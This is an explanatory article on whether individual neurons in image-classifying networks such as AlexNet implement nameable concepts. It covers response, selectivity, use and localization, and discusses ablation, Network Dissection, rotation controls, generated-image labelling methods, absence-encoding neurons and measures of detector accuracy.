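# Finding neurons that implement human concepts in vision networks, by clustering and ablation

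## What does it mean for neurons to implement a concept?

An image classifier is a program that gives a photograph a label, such as "bedroom" or "steam train". Many classifiers are neural networks, large collections of simple computing elements called neurons. Training on labelled photographs determines the neurons' settings, so no programmer decides what any one neuron will do, and researchers have to find out by experiment. Some neurons respond to things that people have words for.

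Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, show one such neuron, neuron 115 in the fifth layer of a network trained to name kinds of places. They took the nine photographs that activated the neuron most strongly, marked the regions where the activation was high, and described the neuron as selective for beds. The training labels were names of places, such as "bedroom" and "youth hostel", and did not include "bed".

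People who call neuron 115 the network's bed detector mean that it responds strongly to beds. They may also mean that it stays quiet for everything else, that the network's answers depend on it, or that the network recognizes beds there and nowhere else. An experiment can support any one of these claims and leave the others open. *ConceptTracer* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting neurons, still treats whether single neurons respond strongly to single concepts as a central question. It links the idea to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that fires only for one's grandmother.

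### Neurons, channels and activations

Neuron 115 belongs to AlexNet, an early and much-studied network. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* introduced AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by layers that combine information from the whole image. The last layer scores each of 1,000 labels, or 365 in the version trained on places.

Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the first layer starts from the pixels. A convolutional layer uses small grids of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. It slides each grid across its input, and at each position it multiplies the values under the grid by the weights and adds up the products. A rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative sum with zero. The result is a coarse map of the image, with large values where the local pattern fits the weights.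 A grid and its map together form a channel, and the values in the map are the channel's activations.

Researchers commonly treat a whole channel as one neuron, because the same weights produce every value in its map. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) does this. Others use the terms "unit", "filter" or "feature map". The original AlexNet paper counts each position in each map separately, which gives the network 500,000 neurons. Counted by channel, the five convolutional layers have 1,376 neurons in total, including 256 in the fifth.

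To measure how strongly a neuron responds to an image, researchers reduce its activation map to a single number. Some take the highest value in the map, and others add up the absolute values. For a neuron that detects beds, the highest value indicates whether there is a bed anywhere in the image, while the sum also tends to grow with the size of the bed.

Two photo datasets are common in this research. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 object classes, and Places has 1.6 million in 365 scene classes, such as kitchen or coast. Researchers often train the same network architecture on each and compare the neurons.

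### Concepts and classes

A class is one of the labels that the network learns to predict. A concept is any visual property that people can name and recognise in an image. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) sorts concepts into colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. In the datasets described here, each photograph has one class but shows many concepts. Even a single pixel can belong to several concepts. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as black, leg and cat.

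Some concepts are also classes, such as "waterfall", which is a label in Places. Many are not, and these are more interesting because the network was not given labels for them in training. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that responds to airplanes in a network trained on Places. The labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", but not "airplane", and photographs in those classes do not always contain an airplane. A picture of an empty runway can therefore help distinguish a neuron for the class "runway" from one for the concept "airplane", since only the first should respond to it.

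### Four claims about one neuron

To say that neuron 115 implements the concept "bed" is to make some or all of these claims:

1. Response: the neuron's activation rises when there is a bed in the image.
2. Selectivity: it rises for little else.
3. Use: the network draws on the neuron in tasks that involve beds.
4. Localization: that work is done in this neuron and not elsewhere.

Philosophers and neuroscientists make similar distinctions. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) argues that for part of a model to represent a concept, it must activate on instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating it must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) use four headings for brain activity, including separate ones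 for whether a response carries information about a feature, whether it stays the same when other features change, and whether the brain uses it.

Higher activation on photographs with beds than on photographs without them is some evidence that neurons respond to beds, but they may instead be responding to the pillows, lamps and indoor light that tend to appear in the same photographs. Pohl and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which the ripe apples are always red. A brain response to redness could then be mistaken for a response to ripeness, and only apples that stay green when ripe can separate the two. Freiesleben gives a similar example for image networks, in which basketballs are the only orange things in the test set.

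A better test changes only the concept and leaves the rest of the image the same. *LINE* (2026), which describes a method for labelling neurons automatically, does this with an image-editing model. When the model erased only the volcano from a scene, the activation of a neuron labelled "volcano" fell to near zero. A "steam train" neuron behaved the same way. The editing sometimes fails to remove the object or leaves artefacts, so a failed test could be due to either a wrong label or a bad edit.

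A neuron can pass this test and still not be selective. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active on the first three only. It responds to dogs without fail. But one of the three pictures that activate it shows a cat, and the right label is "pet". Two different proportions are at work here:

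| Label tried | Share of pictures with the label that activate the neuron | Share of activating pictures that have the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The middle column measures response and the right-hand column measures selectivity. (If the neuron is treated as a detector, the right-hand column is its precision. Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.) To test selectivity, a researcher has to start from everything that activates the neuron, because pictures of dogs alone can't show whether it also responds to cats.

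Pohl and colleagues draw a related contrast using information theory. If s is the feature and r is the response, H is the uncertainty about a quantity, and I(s; r) is the amount by which knowing either s or r reduces uncertainty about the other. Their sensitivity, I(s; r)/H(s), is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Their specificity, I(s; r)/H(r), is the share of the uncertainty about the response that the feature removes. For the six pictures, "dog" has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.46, and "pet" scores 1 on both. Neither measure depends on whether the feature raises or lowers the response, so a neuron that responded to every picture except the pets would also score 1 on both for "pet".

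For classes, Zhou and colleagues use a simpler index from earlier work. It is the neuron's mean activation on one class minus its mean on all the others, divided by the sum of the two means. It runs from 0 (no difference) to 1 (active for one class only). The averaging can mislead. Suppose a neuron in a Places network has a mean activation of 10 for bedrooms, 10 for one unrelated class and 0 for the remaining 363. Its mean over the other 364 classes is about 0.03, so its index for bedrooms is 0.99, although it responds equally to both classes. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common, and are called polysemantic. The index can also be low for a neuron that responds reliably to wheels, because wheels appear in many classes of vehicle.

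Suppose neuron 115 is perfectly selective for beds. The next layer may still multiply its activation by weights close to zero, so that nothing downstream depends on it. Pohl and colleagues describe a similar brain area, which is active only because activity spills over from a neighbouring area. Its activity correlates with the stimulus and even with the person's behaviour, because all of them share a cause, but it plays no part in the decision. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Use and usability* that a system may not use information even when it is relevant to the system's goals and in an easily readable format.

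Evidence that the network uses a neuron therefore has to come from interfering with it. The most common way is ablation, which means disabling a neuron in the trained network, for instance by setting its weights to zero, and measuring what changes. "Bed" is not a label in Places, so one has to look for damage in classes where beds matter, as Zhou and colleagues did with neuron 115. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ablates the neurons associated with a class to test whether they are necessary for the network's answer, and also amplifies them to test whether they are sufficient to switch the answer to that class.

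An ablation that does no damage is harder to interpret than one that does. If two neurons both respond to beds and the later layers can work with either, ablating one will change little, even though the network uses both. This is plausible because Bau, Zhu and colleagues found that several concepts, including "airplane" and "head", matched more than one neuron in the same layer.

Those duplicates are also a case of use without localization. Each airplane neuron may contribute to recognising airfields, but no single one is the place where the network recognises airplanes. The same can happen in early layers. Ablating a first-layer neuron that responds to edges may well hurt the recognition of bedrooms, but nobody would therefore call it a bed neuron.

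Testing whether an ability is localized in one neuron takes two experiments. Removing the neuron should destroy the ability, and removing the other neurons in its layer should leave it mostly intact. Bau, Zhu and colleagues ran both tests on small sets of neurons. If a neuron for beds passed both, that can support the claim that later layers get their information about beds through this neuron and no other in its layer. It would not mean that the neuron recognises beds unaided, because its activation is computed from the previous layer, where much of the recognition may already be complete.

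The four claims can't be ranked so that each one implies the weaker ones. For example, localization would hold without selectivity if all the information about beds passed through one neuron that also carried all the information about waterfalls.

### From one neuron to a group

Each claim can also be made about groups of neurons. Hod and colleagues describe an idealised network whose neurons fall into subsets, with three properties: every sub-task is necessary for good performance (use), only one subset carries out each sub-task (localization), and each subset carries out only one sub-task (selectivity). Real networks will meet these conditions only in part, and the practical question is how closely they do so.

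A group of neurons can respond to a concept, such as beds, in two ways. Every neuron in the group may activate on beds, or only the combination may indicate a bed. For example, if one neuron responds to beds and waterfalls and another to beds and trucks, neither responds only to beds, but in photographs of a single object both are active at once only when the object is a bed. A study that looks for neurons that behave alike could miss the second kind of group entirely.

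A whole layer trivially passes the tests of use and localization for any concept whose information has to go through it. The group must therefore also be selective, so that researchers can't make it qualify just by adding more neurons.

A layer of 256 neurons has too many possible groups to test them all. Clustering narrows the choice by sorting the neurons into groups whose members have strong connections or similar activity, and it needs no concept labels. The resulting groups are only candidates, because clustering alone doesn't show what a group does.

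Ablation then tests whether a candidate group of neurons matters. The researcher disables the whole group and measures how much accuracy falls, overall or for each class. A large drop shows that the network depended on those neurons, but it doesn't show which concept they carried, or whether they carried one at all.

### Why the comparison must be with random groups

Suppose that disabling a cluster of 30 neurons lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. To interpret that drop, we need to know how much accuracy would fall if we disabled 30 random neurons instead. Removing more neurons generally does more harm, so the comparison group must be the same size. It must also come from the same layer, because *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) examined damage against both the size and the depth of the removed part and found that the effect varied greatly with depth. Any ablation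 also gives later layers patterns of activity unlike those in training, which may itself lower accuracy. This also happens when a matched random group is disabled, so the comparison controls for at least some of that effect.

Similarity of response needs the same control. Bau, Zhou and colleagues found that colours and textures dominate the lower layers of AlexNet. Any handful of neurons there will therefore have something in common, so the neurons in a cluster must respond more alike than neurons in that layer generally do.

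For each cluster, Hod and colleagues compare its neurons in a given layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. If the clustering were no better than chance, the cluster's neurons would beat all 19 random groups about one time in twenty. The researchers exclude groups that fill the layer, since every random group would then be identical, and groups of only one neuron.

Random control groups matched to a cluster on size and layer can still differ from it in other ways. Zhou and colleagues found that ablating neurons with larger weights tends to do more damage. A clustering algorithm that works from connection weights could plausibly group such neurons together. Ablating that cluster would then do more damage than ablating its random controls, even if its neurons had no concept in common.

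## Do single neurons respond to concepts people can name?

Neuron 115 is one example, and a few of AlexNet's 1,376 convolutional neurons would probably look meaningful by chance. To find out how common such neurons are, a researcher has to label every neuron in a layer by the same procedure. An early study had people write the labels. Later studies compared the neurons' responses with the labels in a dataset, and the newest use AI models to propose a label and then generate pictures to test it.

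### Labels from human raters

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied an AlexNet trained on 2.4 million photographs from 205 scene classes in Places. They first checked whether the network as a whole recognises scenes by their objects. They took correctly classified photographs in which people had outlined every object, and deleted one object at a time until the network misclassified the photograph. At each step they deleted the object whose removal lowered the correct class's score least. What remained was roughly the minimum the network needed. A bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. A bookcase remained in 96% of bookstores.

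They collected the 60 images that activated each neuron most and cut out the part of each image responsible for the activation. They estimated the size of that part by covering a small square of the image at each of about 5,000 positions and recording where this changed the activation. The part averaged 72 pixels across for neurons in the fifth layer, although the architecture lets each of them receive input from a square 195 pixels across.

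Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at the 60 cut-outs for a neuron. They wrote down the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit it, and put the theme into one of six groups, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. To check quality, the researchers mixed in three images that did not belong, and a worker had to reject all three before submitting.

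A neuron's precision was the share of the 60 images that fitted the theme the worker had chosen. In each layer, about 60% of the neurons had a precision above 75%. Precision doesn't measure whether different people would choose the same theme, and it leaves out all the images that activate the neuron less strongly.

In the fifth layer, 141 of the 256 neurons detected objects by this method. Often, several neurons detected the same kind of object. Fifteen detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. Each lamp neuron preferred a different type of lamp. In the same architecture trained on ImageNet, which has many classes of animals, fifteen neurons detected dogs and several more detected parts of dogs.

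Zhou and colleagues also asked why the Places network had neurons for some objects and not for others. The network might learn the objects it sees most often, or the ones that help most in telling scenes apart. The number of neurons that detect an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how common the object is, and 0.84 with the number of scene classes for which it was the most informative clue. The higher correlation fits the idea that training produces detectors for what the task requires, though a correlation can't show that the network uses them.

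### How Network Dissection labels a neuron

Paying people to look at every neuron becomes impractical in large networks, and each worker describes neurons in their own words. Bau and colleagues' Network Dissection replaced the workers with a fixed list of concepts and a score that a computer can calculate. The procedure has six steps.

1. Assemble images in which the concepts are already marked. The researchers merged five existing collections into a dataset called Broden (for "broadly and densely labeled"), which covers 1,197 concepts. For most concepts the labels say which pixels belong to it. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, and a program assigns each pixel one of eleven colour names.
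2. Run all the images through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position of its map. Set a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these values exceed. Each neuron gets its own threshold.
3. Enlarge the activation map to the size of the labelled image. In AlexNet's fifth layer the map has only 13 × 13 values, so the method fills in the values between them by interpolation.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels are the neuron's mask M.
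5. Compare M with the pixels L that carry the label for a concept. The score is the intersection over union: the number of pixels in both M and L, divided by the number in at least one of them. Both numbers are totals over the dataset, leaving out images that have no labels of the relevant type.
6. Count the neuron as a detector for the concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest score.

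Suppose a neuron's masks cover 50,000 pixels in all, beds cover 40,000, and 18,000 pixels are in both. The union is 50,000 + 40,000 − 18,000 = 72,000 pixels, and the score is 18,000 / 72,000 = 0.25. This would be a very good result. In the extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) single out bus and airplane detectors that score above 0.25 as especially good.

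The cut-off is much lower. With the same totals, an overlap of 3,500 pixels gives 3,500 / 86,500, or just over 0.04, so the neuron counts as a bed detector even though only 7% of the pixels in its mask show beds. But high scores are hard to reach for common concepts, because the threshold in step 2 keeps the masks small. If a concept covered 5% of all pixels, a neuron whose mask fell entirely on that concept would score only about 0.1.

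The number of detectors depends heavily on the cut-off. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the counts but the ranking of the networks stayed stable, so comparisons between networks are more reliable than any single count.

### Which neurons, in which networks

Zhou and colleagues checked the automatic labels against human ones. Three people had written a short description of each neuron in AlexNet, and other raters judged whether the description was valid. The table gives the number of neurons with a valid description in each convolutional layer. These counts do not depend on the 0.04 cut-off.

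| Layer | Neurons | With valid description | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Nearly all the describable neurons in the first layer respond to colours or textures, while well over half of those in the fifth respond to objects. The share of neurons that people could describe was lowest in the second layer, at 49%, and highest in the fifth, at 76%.

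For these describable neurons, raters then saw 15 highly activating images and a label, without knowing whether a person or the program had written it. In the fifth layer, they accepted 91% of the human labels and 71% of the automatic ones. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden has too few simple colours and textures to describe what those neurons respond to. Sometimes the two labels differed but neither was clearly wrong. People described one fourth-layer neuron as responding to horizontal lines, while the program labelled it "crosswalk". The neuron's top images can fit both labels, but only a neuron that responds to horizontal lines in general should also respond to a striped shirt.

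To compare architectures, the researchers counted the concepts that had at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper networks tended to have more. Dividing each count by the number of neurons in the layer puts VGG first. Training on Places produced detectors for more concepts than training on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects.

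The training task probably shapes a network's detectors too. Zhou and colleagues examined twelve networks that had learned without human labels, by solving tasks such as putting shuffled pieces of a picture back in place or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One network, trained to colour black-and-white photographs, had almost no colour detectors because it never received colour as input. A network trained to write captions had many object detectors. The correlation of 0.84 for useful objects also supports an effect of the task.

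The random starting weights matter less. When the researchers retrained AlexNet from different ones, they found a similar number of detectors each time. Tripling the number of neurons in the fifth layer clearly increased the number of distinct concepts detected, but widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added few more.

A neuron's concept can also change with further training. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and continued training it on Places. Of the 256 neurons in the fifth layer, 139 kept their concept. Neuron 15 switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and two other dog neurons switched to horses and cows. For 109 of the 117 neurons that changed, the researchers saw a resemblance between the old and new concepts, most often in shape or texture. Neuron 15 was probably responding in part to something simpler than "white dog" or "waterfall".

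### Are neurons better than random mixtures?

All of this could be true even if single neurons were not special. At each position of the fifth-layer map, the activations of the 256 neurons give the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Any other direction in that space is a weighted mixture of neurons, which researchers can score against Broden in the same way. Perhaps most directions match some concept, and researchers find concepts in single neurons only because that is where they look. An earlier study had reported no difference between single neurons and random mixtures, and Bau and colleagues took this as the default view to test.

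Their test rotates the layer by multiplying its 256 activations by a random rotation matrix Q, which gives 256 new values, each a mixture of all the old ones. This loses no information, as an example with two neurons shows. If neuron A responds to beds and neuron B to waterfalls, a 45-degree rotation gives the new values (A + B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2. The first rises for both beds and waterfalls, so it doesn't distinguish them. But adding the two new values gives √2 B, and subtracting the second from the first gives √2 A, so both original activations can be recovered.

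In the same way, a network can undo the rotation before its next layer and give exactly the same answers. Zhou and colleagues also checked that later layers can learn from the rotated values directly. Retraining AlexNet's top layers raised its accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it.

Fully rotating AlexNet's fifth layer reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%. If most directions matched a concept, the rotated layer would have had about as many detectors as the original. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the amount of rotation. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on Places and on ImageNet, and found a drop in both.

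This is good evidence that neurons line up with nameable concepts far more often than random directions do. It's weaker evidence that neurons are the best place to look for concepts, because the comparison is only with random directions. A direction chosen to fit "bed" might match that concept better than any neuron in the layer. The rotated network gives the same answers, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't depend on its concepts lining up with neurons.

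The comparison also showed that judging neurons by the images that activate them most can be misleading. One random mixture looked like a convincing head detector in its top images, but over the whole dataset it scored lower than the best single neuron for heads.

Bau and colleagues suspect that something like a rotation can happen during ordinary training. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the activations in each layer, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors. They guess that the rescaling makes it easier for training to turn the axes away from the concepts.

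### Labels that have to pass a test

Network Dissection can only find concepts that are in Broden, so a neuron that responds to something else gets a low score or a wrong label. The paper on *LINE* describes two later methods that loosened this limit. MILAN (2022) trained a captioning model on people's descriptions of neurons so that it could produce free text. CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, to match a neuron's top images with a long list of possible labels, and it doesn't need images with outlined objects. In both methods, the label describes images already known to activate the neuron, so an accidental resemblance among those images can produce a wrong label. Two methods from 2026 test the label on new images.

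*LINE* labels a neuron by starting with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, five for the classes that activate the neuron most and five chosen at random. In each round, a language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new concept, and an image generator makes five pictures of it. The neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model tries to summarize the three highest-scoring concepts as a broader one, and the concept with the highest score becomes the label. For one neuron, early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting", which scored higher than either.

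The evaluation covered 100 neurons from a late layer in each of six networks. One measure was the probability that a picture generated from a neuron's label activates the neuron more than a control picture does, where 0.5 is chance. This probability averaged 0.95 for *LINE* and 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. For about a quarter of the neurons, the language model had proposed the winning label, which was not in the starting list.

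This measure favours LINE, because LINE searches for labels with the same image generator that the benchmark uses to test them. When the researchers gave LINE a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. They also tested the labels on real images, by correlating the neuron's activation on each image with another model's rating of how well the image fits the label. LINE again had the best average, but the correlation was only about 0.05. It may be low partly because of the model that rates the fit. Even so, a label can predict very well which pictures strongly activate a neuron and still explain little of its activity across a whole dataset.

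In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) keep a neuron only if its activation on the top 1% of images is at least ten times its median activation, because they think a neuron that isn't clearly selective should not get a label. For each remaining neuron, they take the 20 images that activate it most, crop them to the most active region and cluster the crops, since one neuron may respond to several things. They then use CLIP to pick the two concepts that best fit each cluster.

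In the last step, an image generator draws each concept, and the researchers measure the activation rate, which is the share of drawings that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of real images do. One neuron received two candidate labels from its top images, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Their activation rates were 0.26 and 0.98, so the researchers kept only the second.

On ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, 46% for MILAN and 45% for Network Dissection. Ji and colleagues describe their labels as about 1.5 times as likely to activate the neuron as those of the best earlier method. But the 86% covers only the labels left after the method's last step, which discards those with below-average rates. Without that step, the average was 73%. Some of the remaining lead over CLIP-Dissect's 58% may come from the first step, which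 drops the neurons that are hardest to label.

The two papers also disagree about cropping. Ji and colleagues crop images to remove irrelevant background. The paper on *LINE* attributes an earlier method's poor results to cropping, arguing that crops are often so hard to interpret that the labels come out too broad. It doesn't test this explanation directly.

Generated pictures mainly test whether a neuron responds to a concept, and provide much less evidence about whether it responds only to that concept. If a neuron responds to both hens and trucks, the label "hen" will still pass, because a few trucks among the control pictures would hardly change the result. The *LINE* paper acknowledges a related problem. When a neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, the loop may explore only one of them.

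LINE's other test, which erased a volcano from a photograph, also measures what the neuron responds to. The drop in activation shows that the volcano was driving the neuron, but the activation would have dropped just as much if later layers did not use the neuron's output at all. Testing whether the network uses a neuron requires ablation. In the one example Ji and colleagues give, they disabled a neuron in ResNet-50 that responds mainly to cats' eyes, and accuracy fell mostly for classes of cats.

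### Neurons that respond to what is missing

The methods described so far start from images that strongly activate a neuron and look for what those images contain, so they can miss a neuron that is active partly because something is absent. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image, with the rest unchanged, lowers the neuron's activation.

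A neuron can detect the absence of a concept if it has a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept, and some other input that keeps it active when the concept is absent. Hesse and colleagues trained a very small network to tell whether an image of scattered red and blue pixels also contained a green one. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a channel that responded to red and blue, and a negative weight from a channel that responded to green. The images that activate this output most contain red and blue pixels, so someone who looked only at those images would label it "red or blue" and miss that it detects the absence of green.

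To look for the same thing in full-sized classifiers, they took each neuron in the last layer before the output and searched ImageNet for the 48 × 48 pixel patches that activated it least. They then pasted one of these patches into a corner of each of the 100 images that activated the neuron most. Pasting anything into a photograph may disturb the network, so they also pasted random patches for comparison.

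| Patch added | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Random patches lowered the average activation by about a tenth, and the least activating patches lowered it by more than two thirds, even though the rest of the image was from one that the neuron responded to strongly. The difference between the two kinds of patch was statistically significant for all 512 neurons in VGG-19 and for 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50. In a vision transformer, which is not convolutional, it was significant for 615 of 768.

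These counts do not mean that nearly every neuron is suppressed by a nameable concept. A significant effect can be small, and Hesse and colleagues' definition of a concept covers any family of image patterns, whether or not people have a word for it. They did find nameable cases by inspecting neurons that mattered for particular classes. One neuron in ResNet-50 responds to features of Border Collies and is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog, which would help the network tell the two breeds apart. The label "Border Collie features" is therefore incomplete, since the neuron may not respond to a Border Collie if a Leonberger is standing next to it.

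The absence of a feature can also affect a network's answers. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. During training, they used a standard correction that penalises the network for relying on the patch when it answers "benign". The corrected network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, but only 17% when the researchers added one, because it still treated the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. When they extended the penalty to the "malignant" output, the network recognised 43% of malignant lesions with a patch.

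## How accurate are neurons as concept detectors?

A neuron can be a poor detector of a concept even when its label is right. Most of the labels described so far come from the images that activate a neuron most strongly, which are a tiny fraction of the images it responds to. To judge the neuron as a detector, a researcher has to set an activation threshold, treat every image above it as a "yes", and count the mistakes over a whole dataset.

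### Hits and false alarms

An image that shows the concept is a hit if it activates the neuron above the threshold, and a miss if it doesn't. An image without the concept that activates the neuron above the threshold is a false alarm. Four measures follow from these counts:

- Precision, as before, is the share of images above the threshold that show the concept.
- The hit rate, or recall, is the share of images with the concept that are above the threshold.
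- The false-alarm rate is the share of images without the concept that are above the threshold. Specificity is 1 minus this rate.
- Informedness is recall plus specificity minus 1, which equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a neuron that responds equally often with and without the concept.

In this invented example, a dataset has 10,000 photographs, 500 of which show a lamp. The table gives one neuron's results at three thresholds.

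| Images above threshold | With lamp | Without lamp | Precision | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Informedness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 57 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| 1,150 | 200 | 950 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 4,200 | 400 | 3,800 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At the middle threshold, this neuron misses 300 of the 500 lamps and responds to 950 photographs without one. At the lowest threshold, it detects most of the lamps and has its highest informedness, but nine in ten of the photographs above that threshold show no lamp. Someone who looked only at the top 60 images would miss these errors and call the neuron an excellent lamp detector.

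### The most selective neurons in AlexNet

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found this pattern in AlexNet. They recorded the activations of 5,210 neurons in the fifth convolutional layer and the two layers after it, fc6 and fc7, for the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly.

They calculated each neuron's precision, the largest share of its top 60 images that belonged to a single class. They also calculated class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), the index described earlier that compares a neuron's mean activation on one class with its mean on all the others. Both measures made many neurons look selective. Of the 2,239 fc7 neurons they examined, 14 had a precision above 0.9 and 1,487 had a CCMAS above 0.9.

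Other measures gave much lower estimates. Neuron 255 in fc7 had a precision of 0.97 for Monarch butterflies, but at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarchs did. No other neuron did better on this test. The test is strict, because one odd photograph among 720,000 can decide the result. But the results were similar when Gale and colleagues allowed 5% of the images above the threshold to be from other classes.

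Neuron 1199 in fc6 is much like the invented lamp neuron. Monarchs appear in 59 of its top 60 images. But the dataset has 1,241 Monarchs, so the top 60 contain only 5% of them, and 72 Monarchs did not activate the neuron at all.

The highest informedness of any neuron was 0.91, again for Monarchs. Gale and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" above 99% for this neuron at its best threshold, and of at least 96% for every neuron. These figures must be the share of images above the threshold that came from other classes, because the false-alarm rate as defined above can't exceed 9% when informedness is 0.91. Even for that share, 99% looks slightly too high. If 9% of the other photographs (about 65,000) and all 1,241 Monarchs were above the threshold, 98% of the images above it would come from other classes.

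The share is so high mainly because Monarchs are rare, at about one photograph in 580. If a neuron responded to every Monarch and to just 1% of the other photographs, 85% of the photographs above its threshold would still show something else. Informedness does not depend on how rare Monarchs are, so the threshold that maximizes it can be very permissive. The low hit rates at strict thresholds are therefore better evidence against these neurons than the 99% figure.

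CCMAS was the least reliable measure. The hidden neuron with the highest CCMAS, 0.94, had no more than 11 images of any one class among its top 100. Many neurons have zero activation for most images (83% for neuron 1199), so a modest response to one class is enough to produce a high CCMAS. The same neuron can also score highly for several classes. Neuron 0 in fc7 had a CCMAS of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans, at 14%.

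Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest that one reasonable minimum is a threshold at which the neuron has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They conclude that the hidden layers of these networks contain no object detectors, only neurons that respond to unknown features weakly correlated with a class.

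### A good wheel detector is a bad bus detector

The AlexNet tests count a response as wrong whenever the image comes from outside one output class. This understates the accuracy of neurons whose concept is not a class. Suppose that wheels appear in 20 of 1,000 equally large classes, and that a neuron responds to every image with wheels and to nothing else. As a detector of school buses, it has a hit rate of 1, a false-alarm rate of about 2% and an informedness of 0.98, but 95% of the images that activate it are not of school buses. An accurate detector of a broad concept would therefore have high informedness and low precision, much as Gale and colleagues found.

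Gale and colleagues' version of precision has the same limitation, because it counts only output classes. In the original method, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues let workers name any theme they saw in the top 60 images. A neuron that responds to wheels could therefore have a precision of 1 by the original method and a very low precision by Gale and colleagues' version.

This reply only partly defends the best Monarch neuron. Its informedness of 0.91 means it responded to at least 91% of the Monarchs, but according to Gale and colleagues' figures, Monarchs were at most 4% of the images above its threshold. It must therefore have responded to at least 27,000 other photographs, about as many as 37 average classes contain. If the neuron accurately detects any concept, that concept is far broader than butterflies.

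Gale and colleagues came closer to a fair test of a concept when they evaluated Network Dissection. They tested the neurons it had labelled "bus" in three networks on 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The 300 photographs in the classes school bus, trolleybus and minibus counted as buses. The table shows how many of each neuron's top 100 images were buses. Choosing 100 images at random would give 0.3 buses on average.

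| Network | Trained on | Neurons labelled "bus" | Highest count | Median | Lowest count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | Places | 7 | 53 | 19 | 8 |
| GoogLeNet | Places | 17 | 41 | 6 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 25 | 58 | 5 | 0 |

All 49 neurons had a higher mean activation on buses than on other images, so the label "bus" is not arbitrary. But even for the best neuron, 42 of the 100 images that activated it most were not of buses. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the neuron with the highest Network Dissection score for "bus" had no buses among its top 100 images.

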